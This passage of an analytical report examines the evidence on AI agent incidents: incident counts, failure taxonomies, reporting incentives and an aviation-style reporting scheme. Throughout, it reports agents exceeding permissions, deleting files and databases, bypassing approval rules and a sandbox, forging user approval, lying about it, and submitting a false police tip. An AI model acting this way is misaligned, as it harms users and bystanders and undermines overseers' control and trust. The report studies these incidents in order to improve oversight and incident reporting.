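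The larger baseline is also a poor match for agent failures. More than 99% of the reports that passed the first filter scored below 5, and many could have been complaints about chatbots. If people moved from chatbots to agents, total complaints might grow slowly while screenshots of deleted folders grew fast. Such screenshots are also better evidence because they can show both the command and the damage. The share of reports that became incidents nearly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%, and such a shift could cause this even if agents failed no more often per task.

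The paper similarly lists several possible causes, including more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave. It acknowledges that measuring this tendency would require a denominator. Developers could provide one by publishing how many tasks each product handles.

### The count since March

In July 2026, the latest month with a count, the observatory recorded 306 incidents, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The observatory's running total had reached 1,664 by 9 August.

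Much of this near-doubling in July was a return to the level of the spring. The observatory had found ten incidents a day in February and March. The rate was only 5.3 a day in June, then rose to 9.9 in July. It reached a new record of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

The fall between March and June is harder to explain than the later rise, because use of agents was growing quickly. If every agent's user base had grown sixfold, as Codex's did, and the observatory had not changed its method, incidents per user would have fallen more than tenfold. Agents may have become more reliable, or users may have tired of posting about failures such as deleted files. We can't tell which from the count, so it is weak evidence that agents suddenly got worse in July.

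The observatory also says that a growing proportion of its incidents show more serious deception or misalignment (Eastern Eye, *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions*, 2026). Unlike a count, this proportion would not rise just because people posted more of everything. But it would rise if users stopped reporting minor failures and still reported the alarming ones.

### Who posts, and what they can fake

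Software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye. X has many users in the technology industry, and developers are used to reading an agent's commands, so they can often tell when one was wrong. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not notice a missing file for months, and by then may not connect it with the agent. The requirement for an image or link excludes people who describe a failure only in words, and the published search terms are in English. However, confidentiality rules at work keep some developers from posting at all.

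In one of the few consumer cases in the coverage, a gym member in Australia used OpenClaw as a personal agent. Without the user's knowledge, the agent apparently removed another person from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. It later apologised but could not put the other person back. The case became public only because the user found out, since the person who lost the place might never have learned that an agent was involved. The collection probably contains fewer failures that harm a third party in this way than failures that harm the person who posts.

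Faked evidence is a separate problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chatbot links very reliable, because the chatbot company hosts the conversation and the user can't edit it. But coding agents and personal agents mostly work outside these hosted chats, so evidence about them tends to come as screenshots, which are easy to doctor. The scoring model had instructions to mark down jokes, memes, advertising and implausible claims. These instructions should catch careless fakes, but a careful fake would contain the clear transcript and specific detail that earn a high score.

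The researchers looked into the background of some cases but did not contact every poster. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators cannot confirm every Yellow Card report either, but a cluster of similar ones can justify an investigation. The comparison works well for finding such clusters, but it is less helpful for a monthly total, in which a false report counts as much as a true one.

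Real screenshots can mislead as well. In several of the published cases, much of the evidence is the AI system's own admission of fault. One agent recommended a design that kept it at the centre of the user's system and, when challenged, admitted to a "control bias". But a language model asked why it did something will usually give a plausible explanation, and suspicious users tend to ask leading questions, so an admission is much weaker evidence than a log of what the model did. The paper similarly notes that the reasoning a model writes out before answering doesn't always reflect how it reached the answer.

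### When an error counts as "scheming-related"

The most disputable part of the method is the name it gives its findings. The scoring instructions define misalignment broadly enough to include a single action that departs from what the user asked for, so the collection includes the case in which Google's Antigravity erased a user's D: drive, even though the paper says the agent misinterpreted a request to clear a cache. It also includes an agent that gave away about $270,000 in cryptocurrency tokens after a stranger manipulated it.

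Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend the broad category by arguing that ignoring instructions, getting round safeguards and lying to users could be early forms of more dangerous behaviour. They told the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. The egg purchase from early 2025 might well have fallen below the threshold for that reason, since Operator could have misread a remark about adding eggs. The observatory excludes many everyday failures by design, so its total is a poor guide to how many occur. The researchers also concede that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred, and that limited ability may better explain the most harmful cases.

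Even with a transcript, it can be hard to tell whether an agent deceived its user or was confused. In one case, Claude wrote a message approving its own plan to deploy a website, carried out the deployment, which deleted files, and then told the user that they had approved it. The observatory's July report describes more cases of this kind, including an agent that invented an order, in its user's writing style, to delete a folder of source code. These agents may have forged permission and lied about it. A more mundane possibility is that the model, which works by continuing a text, wrote the user's next message as well as its own and then treated it as real. The user loses files either way, but the right fix depends on the cause. Software that reliably marks who wrote each message could prevent the confusion, but might do little to stop an agent that was trying to get around its limits.

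The labels tend to become more alarming as the figures spread. The paper defines its 698 cases as "scheming-related incidents" but labels them "misalignment incidents" in its charts, and later press coverage describes such cases as "loss of control". The OECD monitor's automated explanation of the July figures lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the observatory had said that most of its incidents caused no significant harm.

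Scoring the two elements separately would avoid some of this confusion. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, does this in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a much smaller catalogue of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Each case has one score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and another for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both. An agent that knowingly exceeds its instructions and then reports honestly what it did would score only for overreach. The observatory's scoring model also rated misalignment and covertness separately for every post, but the paper gives totals only for the combined score.

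## What kinds of failure the records contain

METR's two scores describe how an agent behaved. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead sorted failures by what went wrong between an agent and the people who used it or came across it. They derived a taxonomy of 12 failure modes from 695 incidents.

### Sorting 695 incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. After searching their 3,754 records and removing duplicates, the researchers had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its sources and excluded 255. In 135 of those, the system wasn't an agent; in 52, it had not caused a failure or harm; and in 68, the harm arose elsewhere, for example in a dispute over training data.

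Two researchers then randomly selected 200 incidents, noted what had gone wrong in each, and grouped similar descriptions. The team split a group when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged groups that described the same failure from different positions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes in three stages, which they adapted from older design guidelines for human-AI interaction.

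They also coded each agent's autonomy. Autonomy is *low* if the user takes part in every contribution the agent makes, and *high* if the agent makes and carries out decisions itself while the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or watches. It was low in 453 incidents (65%) and high in 242 (35%). An incident can belong to several modes, so the counts below add up to 1,142, more than the 695 incidents.

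| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 |
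| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
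| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the damage or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
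| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for emotional support or judgement | 54 | 5 |

To test the categories, the same two researchers coded 139 of the incidents independently. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 (behavioural drift) to 0.93 (unclear agent role) on the modes and was 0.95 on autonomy, where 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are high, but the pair had spent sixteen rounds refining the definitions together, so someone who had only read the definitions would probably agree with them less often. The two researchers divided the other 556 incidents between them.

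The counts cover only failures that got into two databases, so they don't measure how often each kind happens, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between them. An agent that buys something without permission leaves a charge on a card statement, but one that reads a private file it didn't need may leave nothing its user would notice. Boundary violations like this could be far more common than the records suggest.

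The 65% figure doesn't show that closely supervised agents fail more often than independent ones. The team's definition of an agent doesn't require it to use tools, and the incidents go back to 2016. The low-autonomy group therefore includes a chatbot that invented newspaper articles, an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it, and an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

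Some of the differences between the two levels also follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene, 54 were at high autonomy. At low autonomy, the user by definition takes part in every step, and so usually has a chance to intervene.

### An email nobody approved

The largest category, boundary violation, includes Operator's purchase of eggs, because Fowler had asked only about prices. A later example is *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database, which involves Instinct, a personal assistant that was open only to selected early users. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her first.

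The email was innocuous, and the entry records no damage from it, but Stanton said the episode had broken her trust, and she disconnected Instinct from her email. Her reaction makes sense, because an assistant that sends a harmless message without asking could also send a harmful one. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. The entry doesn't record which actions these were, or whether Stanton had ever given Instinct general permission to send email.

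Disconnecting an agent may not fully solve the problem either. In the same month another Instinct user, Claire Vo, reported that after she cut off the agent's access to her Google account, it summarised emails it still held. The AI Incident Database lists this as a separate incident. In the taxonomy it would probably count as overextended authority, because Instinct kept using Vo's data after she withdrew permission.

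### Seeing, stopping and undoing

Claude Cowork's deletion of the Davidov family's photos is the taxonomy's example of an agent with high autonomy and limited visibility. Nick Davidov could not see which files Cowork was removing until the photos were gone. If Cowork had listed the files first, he would have had a chance to object.

An agent can work too fast for someone who sees the problem to stop it. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job on a test version of PocketOS's software, which provides a management platform for rental businesses. The agent found an access token (a kind of password for software) for the company's cloud host. The token was meant for managing web domains but could also be used to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent used it to delete the production database and the backups stored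 with it.

The PocketOS case involved a business rather than a consumer, but it shows how little time a person may have to react. According to the OECD, the service was down for 30 hours and the losses included reservations and customer records. The OECD's machine-written summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", while Wang and colleagues emphasise the token's excessive permissions. Both explanations may be correct, but they suggest different fixes. A better model might have understood the task, whereas a token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if the agent had misunderstood it.

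Summer Yue had time to react as she watched on her phone while OpenClaw deleted her emails, but her commands to stop had no effect. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her post: "I had to RUN to my Mac mini." The deletions stopped only when she ended the program on that computer. Her messages were just more input for the model, which could fail to act on them, but the agent could do nothing more once the program had ended.

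Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while IBTimes UK refers to thousands of messages. The title of the AI Incident Database's entry describes the agent only as "reportedly" trying to delete them, so anyone who sorted incidents by title alone might count this one as a near miss in which Yue lost nothing.

Google's Antigravity erased a user's D: drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues classify the case as "no effective repair" and conclude from it that an undo button works only if the original action leaves something to restore. Moving deleted files to the recycle bin by default would therefore protect users even from unforeseen mistakes.

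### People who never used the agent

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard as an experiment. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb didn't know anyone was coming.

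Robb lost some privacy, but he had chosen to use Muse. The failure also affected the buyer, who hadn't made that choice and travelled to Robb's house because of a promise Robb knew nothing about. The buyer presumably thought Robb had written the messages himself, which would make this a case of unclear agent role as well as a boundary violation. The two men later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

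About a week after Muse's launch, it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority Robb had already given it (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). If Robb had unknowingly authorised it to share his address, the permission screen may need more attention than the model.

Confirmation prompts do less for outsiders than for users, because the user answers them. A prompt would probably have spared Muse's buyer a wasted trip, since Robb didn't want a surprise visitor. A prompt would have helped the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list only if the agent's user had been unwilling to take that place. Outsiders also have no stop button and no log to inspect.

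Harm to an outsider can be easy to overlook. Atherton describes an agent that completed a task an open-source project had set aside as a learning exercise for a new contributor, who lost the chance to do it.

### The model and its set-up

Wang and colleagues' main claim, which the egg purchase illustrated, is that what a user can do about a failure depends on the agent's set-up, or *deployment configuration*, and not only on the model inside it. The configuration determines how much the agent does between contacts with the user, whether any contact comes before the damaging step, and whether anyone can reverse that step.

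A different configuration could have changed the outcome of many of these cases, even with the same model. As the team points out, Operator would have returned a list of egg prices if it had only been able to report. The agent at PocketOS would have deleted nothing if its token had covered only web domains, even if it had misread its task just as badly.

The incidents also show why some familiar safeguards fail. Instructions in a prompt don't reliably prevent an action, because the model takes other things into account too. Replit's agent deleted a company's database even though the founder had told it not to change anything. Technical barriers can also fail if an agent inherits a person's elevated permissions. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems.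 It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The evidence for the general claim is weaker than these examples suggest. No two incidents involve the same model attempting the same task under different configurations, so the alternative outcomes are thought experiments, though fairly convincing ones. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so they also involve newer models, different products and different news coverage. The team also excluded events that caused no failure or harm, so the data can't show which checkpoints work best.

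Wang and colleagues also found all 12 modes at both levels of autonomy, and they conclude that greater freedom changes the form of a failure more often than its basic type. But they developed the modes from a collection dominated by low-autonomy cases and kept revising the definitions until they fitted both groups, which they acknowledge partly explains the result. They also could hardly have found that the model's competence mattered more than configuration, because every mode describes a breakdown between an agent and people.

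The model and the configuration are hard to separate in practice. Operator's confirmation rule, which seems like part of its configuration, relied on the model to identify when confirmation was needed, and the test result improved slightly when OpenAI replaced the model. A payment system that blocked every charge until the user entered a code would not depend on the model's judgement in this way.

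As a more direct test, the team proposes giving the same model the same task under several configurations and checking in each one whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure. This experiment could show how much a given safeguard helps, which even a much larger collection of incidents could not.

### Five missing fields

Part of the difficulty is that the databases don't record configurations. Wang and colleagues identify five facts that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC records:

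- the level of autonomy at which the agent was running
- the number of actions between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the outcome
- who bore the harm

The fifth criticism is too strong for the AI Incident Database, whose entries list the people and groups allegedly harmed. Its entry on the gym case lists the member who lost the place as a harmed party, without giving their real name. However, the lists are uneven. The Muse entry lists Robb as both a victim and the person who deployed the agent, but includes the buyer only under broad labels such as "Facebook Marketplace users".

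The other four facts would make many entries much more useful. For Muse, the number of actions since Robb's last instruction would show how long it had been negotiating alone, and a checkpoint field would show whether it should have asked him before giving out his address. But adding fields is not enough. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for whether a safeguard held, and the sources usually don't contain the answer. Most of the missing facts would have to come from the user's settings and the agent's activity log.

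### Broken tools on GitHub and in research papers

Incident databases also miss a more mundane kind of failure, in which the agent simply can't finish its task. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, looked for such failures on GitHub, a website where developers share code and discuss its faults. They compared 1,196 failures from GitHub with 397 from research papers and sorted both sets into 65 types. The largest differences were these:

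| Type of failure | Share of GitHub failures | Share of failures in papers |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent plans badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

Li and colleagues treat the gap as a difference in what each source makes visible, and they don't claim that either source shows how often agents fail in these ways. Researchers may well neglect broken tools, since a run that ended because a website was down is of little use in a paper about how agents reason. GitHub has the opposite bias, because developers go there to report broken software, and an error message is much easier to report than a bad plan, which may go unnoticed.

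Failures that occurred while the agent was carrying out its task, rather than planning it or writing up the result, made up 77% of the GitHub set and 31% of the failures in papers. This gap of 47 percentage points never fell below 43 when the researchers weighted the projects differently, left out the ten largest, or merged repeated mentions. They needed these checks because many of the 467 discussions contributed more than one of the 1,196 failures.

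The GitHub labels appear somewhat less reliable than the Carnegie Mellon ones. A second person, who had not seen the existing labels, classified 150 of the failures, and agreement on the type of failure was 0.65. This was arguably a harder test, though, because there were 65 types to choose from. The GitHub data also end in August 2025 and come from people who build or maintain agent software, so they may not represent the problems of people who use agents for shopping or email.

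The study's most useful distinction for consumer agents is between failures caused by the agent and failures caused by outside conditions. If an agent can't book a table, it may have entered an impossible date, or the restaurant's booking service may have been offline. The user sees the same failed booking either way, but only the impossible date is the agent's fault. Li and colleagues attributed 52% of the GitHub failures mainly to agents and 47% mainly to outside conditions, with a few mixed cases.

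This distinction can help developers decide where to look for a repair. The researchers examined 50 failures that occurred while an agent was using a tool or running code, and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of these fixes were for outside failures, and all ten changed something other than the agent. Of the seven fixes for agents' own mistakes, four changed the agent and three changed its configuration, its software framework or the documentation. The sample is small, but even when the agent had made the mistake, developers sometimes found it easier to change something else.

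## Why users and developers report failures or stay silent

Nearly every public record of an everyday agent failure exists because somebody chose to report it. The user has to notice the failure, realise that the agent caused it, decide that reporting it is worth the effort, and send the report somewhere that someone will read it. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, one failure in 16 would lead to a report that someone read. Developers see some failures that users miss, and they have to decide whether to tell anyone.

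### A syllabus deleted over lunch

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the message he found when he came back. Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. It had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected the notes. In the message, Claude also asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox and posted a screenshot of the message on X.

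Baude easily noticed the failure and worked out its cause because the agent reported what it had done. If the message had mentioned only the page reference, he would probably have noticed the syllabus was missing within days, but he might not have looked for the 2023 notes for months. By then he could easily have blamed Dropbox or himself. Users can't rely on agents to report their mistakes, as Operator's wrong total for the eggs showed. Developers whose agents do report them will receive more complaints than developers whose equally unreliable agents don't.

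The story spread to several countries within days. Tom's Hardware covered it on 6 November, and PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) retold it in Polish the same day. It had reached Russian readers by 8 November through Karpenko (2026), *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*, and Saudi readers a day later through Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026). This coverage adds little evidence because it all seems to come from one post and one screenshot. It also introduced errors. PC Format translated Claude's message as saying that the files cannot be restored, while Sina's translation says only that they have not been restored yet, which fits better with the question about Dropbox.

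Baude lost nothing permanently but got much more attention than the Reddit user who reported losing 48,218 files. Baude was publicly named, and had a title that fits in a headline and a story that anyone who has written a syllabus can understand.

Most of the people named in well-documented cases have similar advantages. Of the ten mentioned so far, at least eight have work closely tied to technology: three are investors, three work in AI, data or software, and two review technology for an audience. Baude is an exception. People in these jobs also tend to try agents early and use them heavily, so they may experience more failures. But an accountant with 40 followers could lose files in the same way without the case ever appearing in a database.

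### What keeps users quiet

People who report that an agent deleted their files can expect to be asked why they gave it access and had no backup. PC Format's summary of the Baude case suggests that readers who use Claude on their own files keep backups, and Sina's article ends with similar advice. The advice is sensible, but it draws attention to the user's carelessness. A well-known professor can probably live with that, but a freelancer who reported losing a client's files would be revealing the mistake to future clients.

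Privacy concerns also deter reporting, especially when a report is detailed. Baude's screenshot revealed little more than some file names. A full log could include everything the agent had read, which for an email assistant includes messages from people who never agreed to share them. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent's browser history and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) as both useful and potentially sensitive. Users may therefore be especially reluctant to post the details that engineers most need.

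People also give up on reporting if they expect no answer. OpenAI replied to Fowler, Meta contacted Robb, and the company behind Instinct responded publicly after Stanton's complaint, but all three people had an audience. Companies may well reply privately to many customers who don't, but a user deciding whether to write in can't see those replies.

The incentives to report also skew which failures get reported. Someone who wants a refund will probably go to the shop or the card issuer, and neither has much reason to pass the complaint on to the agent's developer. Fixing the agent mostly helps future users, since it seldom restores what the victim lost. Some people report simply to warn others. Baude, for example, thought his experience was instructive and that other users should know about it, according to Karpenko.

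The desire for attention is also a strong motive, but it encourages dramatic stories and perhaps exaggeration. People who report a near miss get hardly any of these rewards, since there is nothing to refund and not much of a story.

### Where a complaint can go

A user who does decide to report a failure has several options:

| Channel | Who reads it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button or command in the product | The developer | Outsiders can't learn from it |
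| Customer support | The developer's support staff | Staff may solve the customer's problem without telling the engineers |
| Public issue tracker | Engineers and other users | The user needs some technical confidence and may expose private data |
| Bug bounty | The developer's security team | Most programmes look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Incident database form | Editors, then the public | The user needs a source that others can check |
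| Social media | Anyone | The response depends heavily on who is posting |

Users of coding agents have the most ways to report a failure. Claude Code and Codex both have public issue trackers on GitHub and feedback commands inside the product. Chat products rely more on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic told users that pressing one of these buttons let the company store the whole conversation and use it to improve its models. A whole conversation gives engineers far more to work with than a screenshot, but receiving it does not commit the company to investigating the failure or telling the user what it found.

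A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for finding flaws. In October 2025, Google opened a bounty programme for its AI products. It offered up to $20,000, before bonuses, for "rogue actions" in its main products, meaning attacks that change a victim's account or data. Baude's case would not have qualified under such a rule because it involved no attacker, although the damage could have been just as bad.

Even if a bounty program accepted ordinary mistakes, they would be hard to prove. Security teams usually want to reproduce a flaw before they pay for it, but an agent may do the same task differently each time. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it runs each of its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times because of this randomness. Suppose Claude deletes files in one of every 1,000 attempts to update page numbers. A user who saw this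 happen and repeated the task 20 times would have only a 2% chance of seeing it again (1 − 0.999²⁰).

Users can report a failure to an incident database without reproducing it, but an editor needs a public source to record the case, so an embarrassed user would have to go public first.

### What developers gain and lose by disclosing

Developers can learn about failures from their own logs and tests as well as from complaints. Publishing what they find can help other companies avoid the same mistakes and may increase customers' trust, but it may also attract lawsuits, bad press and regulators. The best evidence of what a developer can expect after admitting a failure comes from the autumn of 2026, though it mostly concerns models that companies were testing rather than agents that consumers were using.

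On 9 October, Anthropic published an account of several unintended actions by its models. In one case from July, Claude was running a test on randomly selected websites when it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a false tip, posing as a possible witness. The site flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic's account included details that other developers could use. The company had told Claude not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It had since moved some tests to offline copies of websites, restricted its web tools and built software to block such actions. Another Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described security practices the company had developed for outside evaluators. A rival that runs similar tests could copy much of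 this without having an incident of its own.

The public reaction was less appreciative. *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, led with the false tip, although the tip had done little harm. According to Slashdot, authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. The White House responded to the disclosures by ordering AI companies to report and correct security incidents. The criticism of the delay is a reason to disclose sooner, but an executive who saw only the headlines might conclude that it was safer not to disclose at all.

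OpenAI had a similar experience after it disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that in September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach. Staying silent might not have prevented the suit, since Hugging Face could have disclosed the breach itself.

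The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it can't have started as a punishment for that disclosure.

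Failures that companies had kept quiet also caused them trouble. In September the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, some previously undisclosed. Florida's attorney general cited that report two days later when asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI. Subpoenas can also reach internal records, so a company that fears them may be tempted to write less down, which would make its failures harder for its own engineers to fix.

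### Why companies may all stay silent

A candid company also risks looking worse than its rivals. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources for its catalogue, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anyone who ranked companies by these numbers would put Anthropic last, even if the only difference was that it had published more. Companies shared another two incidents with METR anonymously, which suggests some will disclose more if nobody can trace the failure to them. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

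A simple example shows how silence can win even if every company would gain from openness. Suppose that companies A and B have each found a different fault in their agents. If either company publishes an account, both gain 3 points: the publisher earns trust and gets outside help, and the other avoids the same fault. Publishing also costs the publisher 4 points in lawsuits and bad press. The numbers are invented, but they give these results:

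| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B publishes, A gets 3 points by staying silent and 2 by publishing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by also staying silent and −1 by publishing. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by staying silent, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had published. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

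One way to encourage developers to publish faults is to make silence riskier. Suppose that a hidden fault has a one in four chance of becoming public anyway, and that the company then receives an extra penalty for having concealed it. If that penalty is more than 4 points, the company loses over a point on average by staying silent, and publishing becomes the better choice. This may already apply to some consumer failures, since a developer can't stop users from posting screenshots. It applies less to patterns that only the developer can see, such as how often its agent deletes files across all its users.

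The other solution is to reduce the burden of disclosure. If the burden of publishing were 2 points instead of 4, each company would gain a point by publishing, whether or not the other did. Both would publish, and each would end up with 4 points.

Real companies have somewhat more room to cooperate than the table suggests. They deal with each other for years, so they can agree to share their failures as long as the others do. Some already publish failures voluntarily. But a company that keeps such an agreement needs a way to check whether its rivals are keeping it too.

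### How aviation made reporting safer

Pilots once had a similar reason to keep quiet, because admitting a mistake to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meant confessing to the agency that could suspend their licence. The FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 and asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would put people off using the system. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports, removes identifying details and analyses what remains.

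People who file aviation safety reports have two kinds of legal protection. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, describes one of them, a federal regulation under which the FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes.

The other protection covers cases in which the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* calls this "the immunity concept" and refers to an FAA advisory circular, AC 00-46F. Under the circular, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

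- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it

NASA returns a dated slip to the pilot and doesn't keep the pilot's name, so the pilot can prove they filed a report, but the FAA can't use NASA's files to find out who did. Pilots also have a reason to report promptly even if they think nobody noticed the mistake, since they can't be sure of that and must file within ten days to be protected.

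The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to the programme's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. In the first half of 2025, NASA received about 11,000 a month, according to *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), a report from ACSF, a charter aviation safety group. The AI Incident Database had about a sixth as many incident numbers in total by November 2026. Each aviation report takes about 30 minutes to make, according to General Aviation News (2025), and many describe events in which nothing was damaged.

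Collecting reports is easier than studying them. In an older InvestigateWest article, Linda Connell, then director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, said staff reviewed every report within three days. They fully processed only 20% of the reports, which meant contacting the reporter, writing a summary and adding the case to the public database. Connell said funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept setting records.

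### Would it work for AI agents?

The model has worked outside aviation. NASA ran a similar system for US railways, under agreements between the rail regulator and individual railway companies, according to a NASA filing on omb.report. But railway workers, like pilots, are trained professionals with jobs to protect. They know what normal operation looks like, and their employers or regulators can tell them about the system.

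Embarrassment, loss of privacy and the expectation that nobody will answer deter consumers from reporting agent failures. Removing names from reports, as NASA does, would help with the first two. Consumers have no licence to suspend, so waiving penalties would do little, except perhaps for people who use agents at work and fear their employer's reaction. A consumer scheme would need some other reward, such as help with recovering files or a reply explaining what went wrong.

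Developers are in some ways more like pilots, because they face penalties and know things that a safety body would want to learn. But a company's identity is much harder to hide than a pilot's, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of companies have widely used agents. A report that an agent lost a user's email while running on a particular chat app might identify the agent's maker without naming it. If the receiving body removed enough detail to prevent this, the report might no longer be useful to other developers.

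The waiver would also need different terms. Pilots often go five years without breaking a rule, but a company whose agent carries out millions of tasks will probably have many failures in a single week, so a five-year rule would soon exclude it. Without such a limit, the company might file reports to avoid penalties for a fault it had no intention of fixing. One compromise would be to protect what a company reports about a failure but not its later decision to leave the fault in place.

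The number of reports could quickly become a problem. If one in 10,000 of the 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work sent a report each week, that would make about 15,000 a month, more than the aviation reporting system receives from all of US aviation. Language models could do some of the sorting, but people would still have to check the serious cases.

A reporting scheme for agents would have an advantage over the aviation system, which relies heavily on what people remember, because an agent's commands and their results are usually logged, often on the developer's servers. A user could let an independent body obtain the log directly, and its staff could remove private material before sharing the case. Baude could then have reported the failure without posting about it, and investigators would have had the commands that deleted his files rather than a screenshot of Claude's apology.

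## What the law obliges developers to report

Reporting to the databases and feedback channels described so far is voluntary. The European Union and several US states require AI developers to make some reports, but lawmakers wrote these requirements for disasters, so they will rarely apply when an agent deletes one person's files.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Two of the duties are in EU law. One of them, Article 73 of the EU AI Act, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The high-risk category covers listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys groceries or tidies folders is normally not high-risk.

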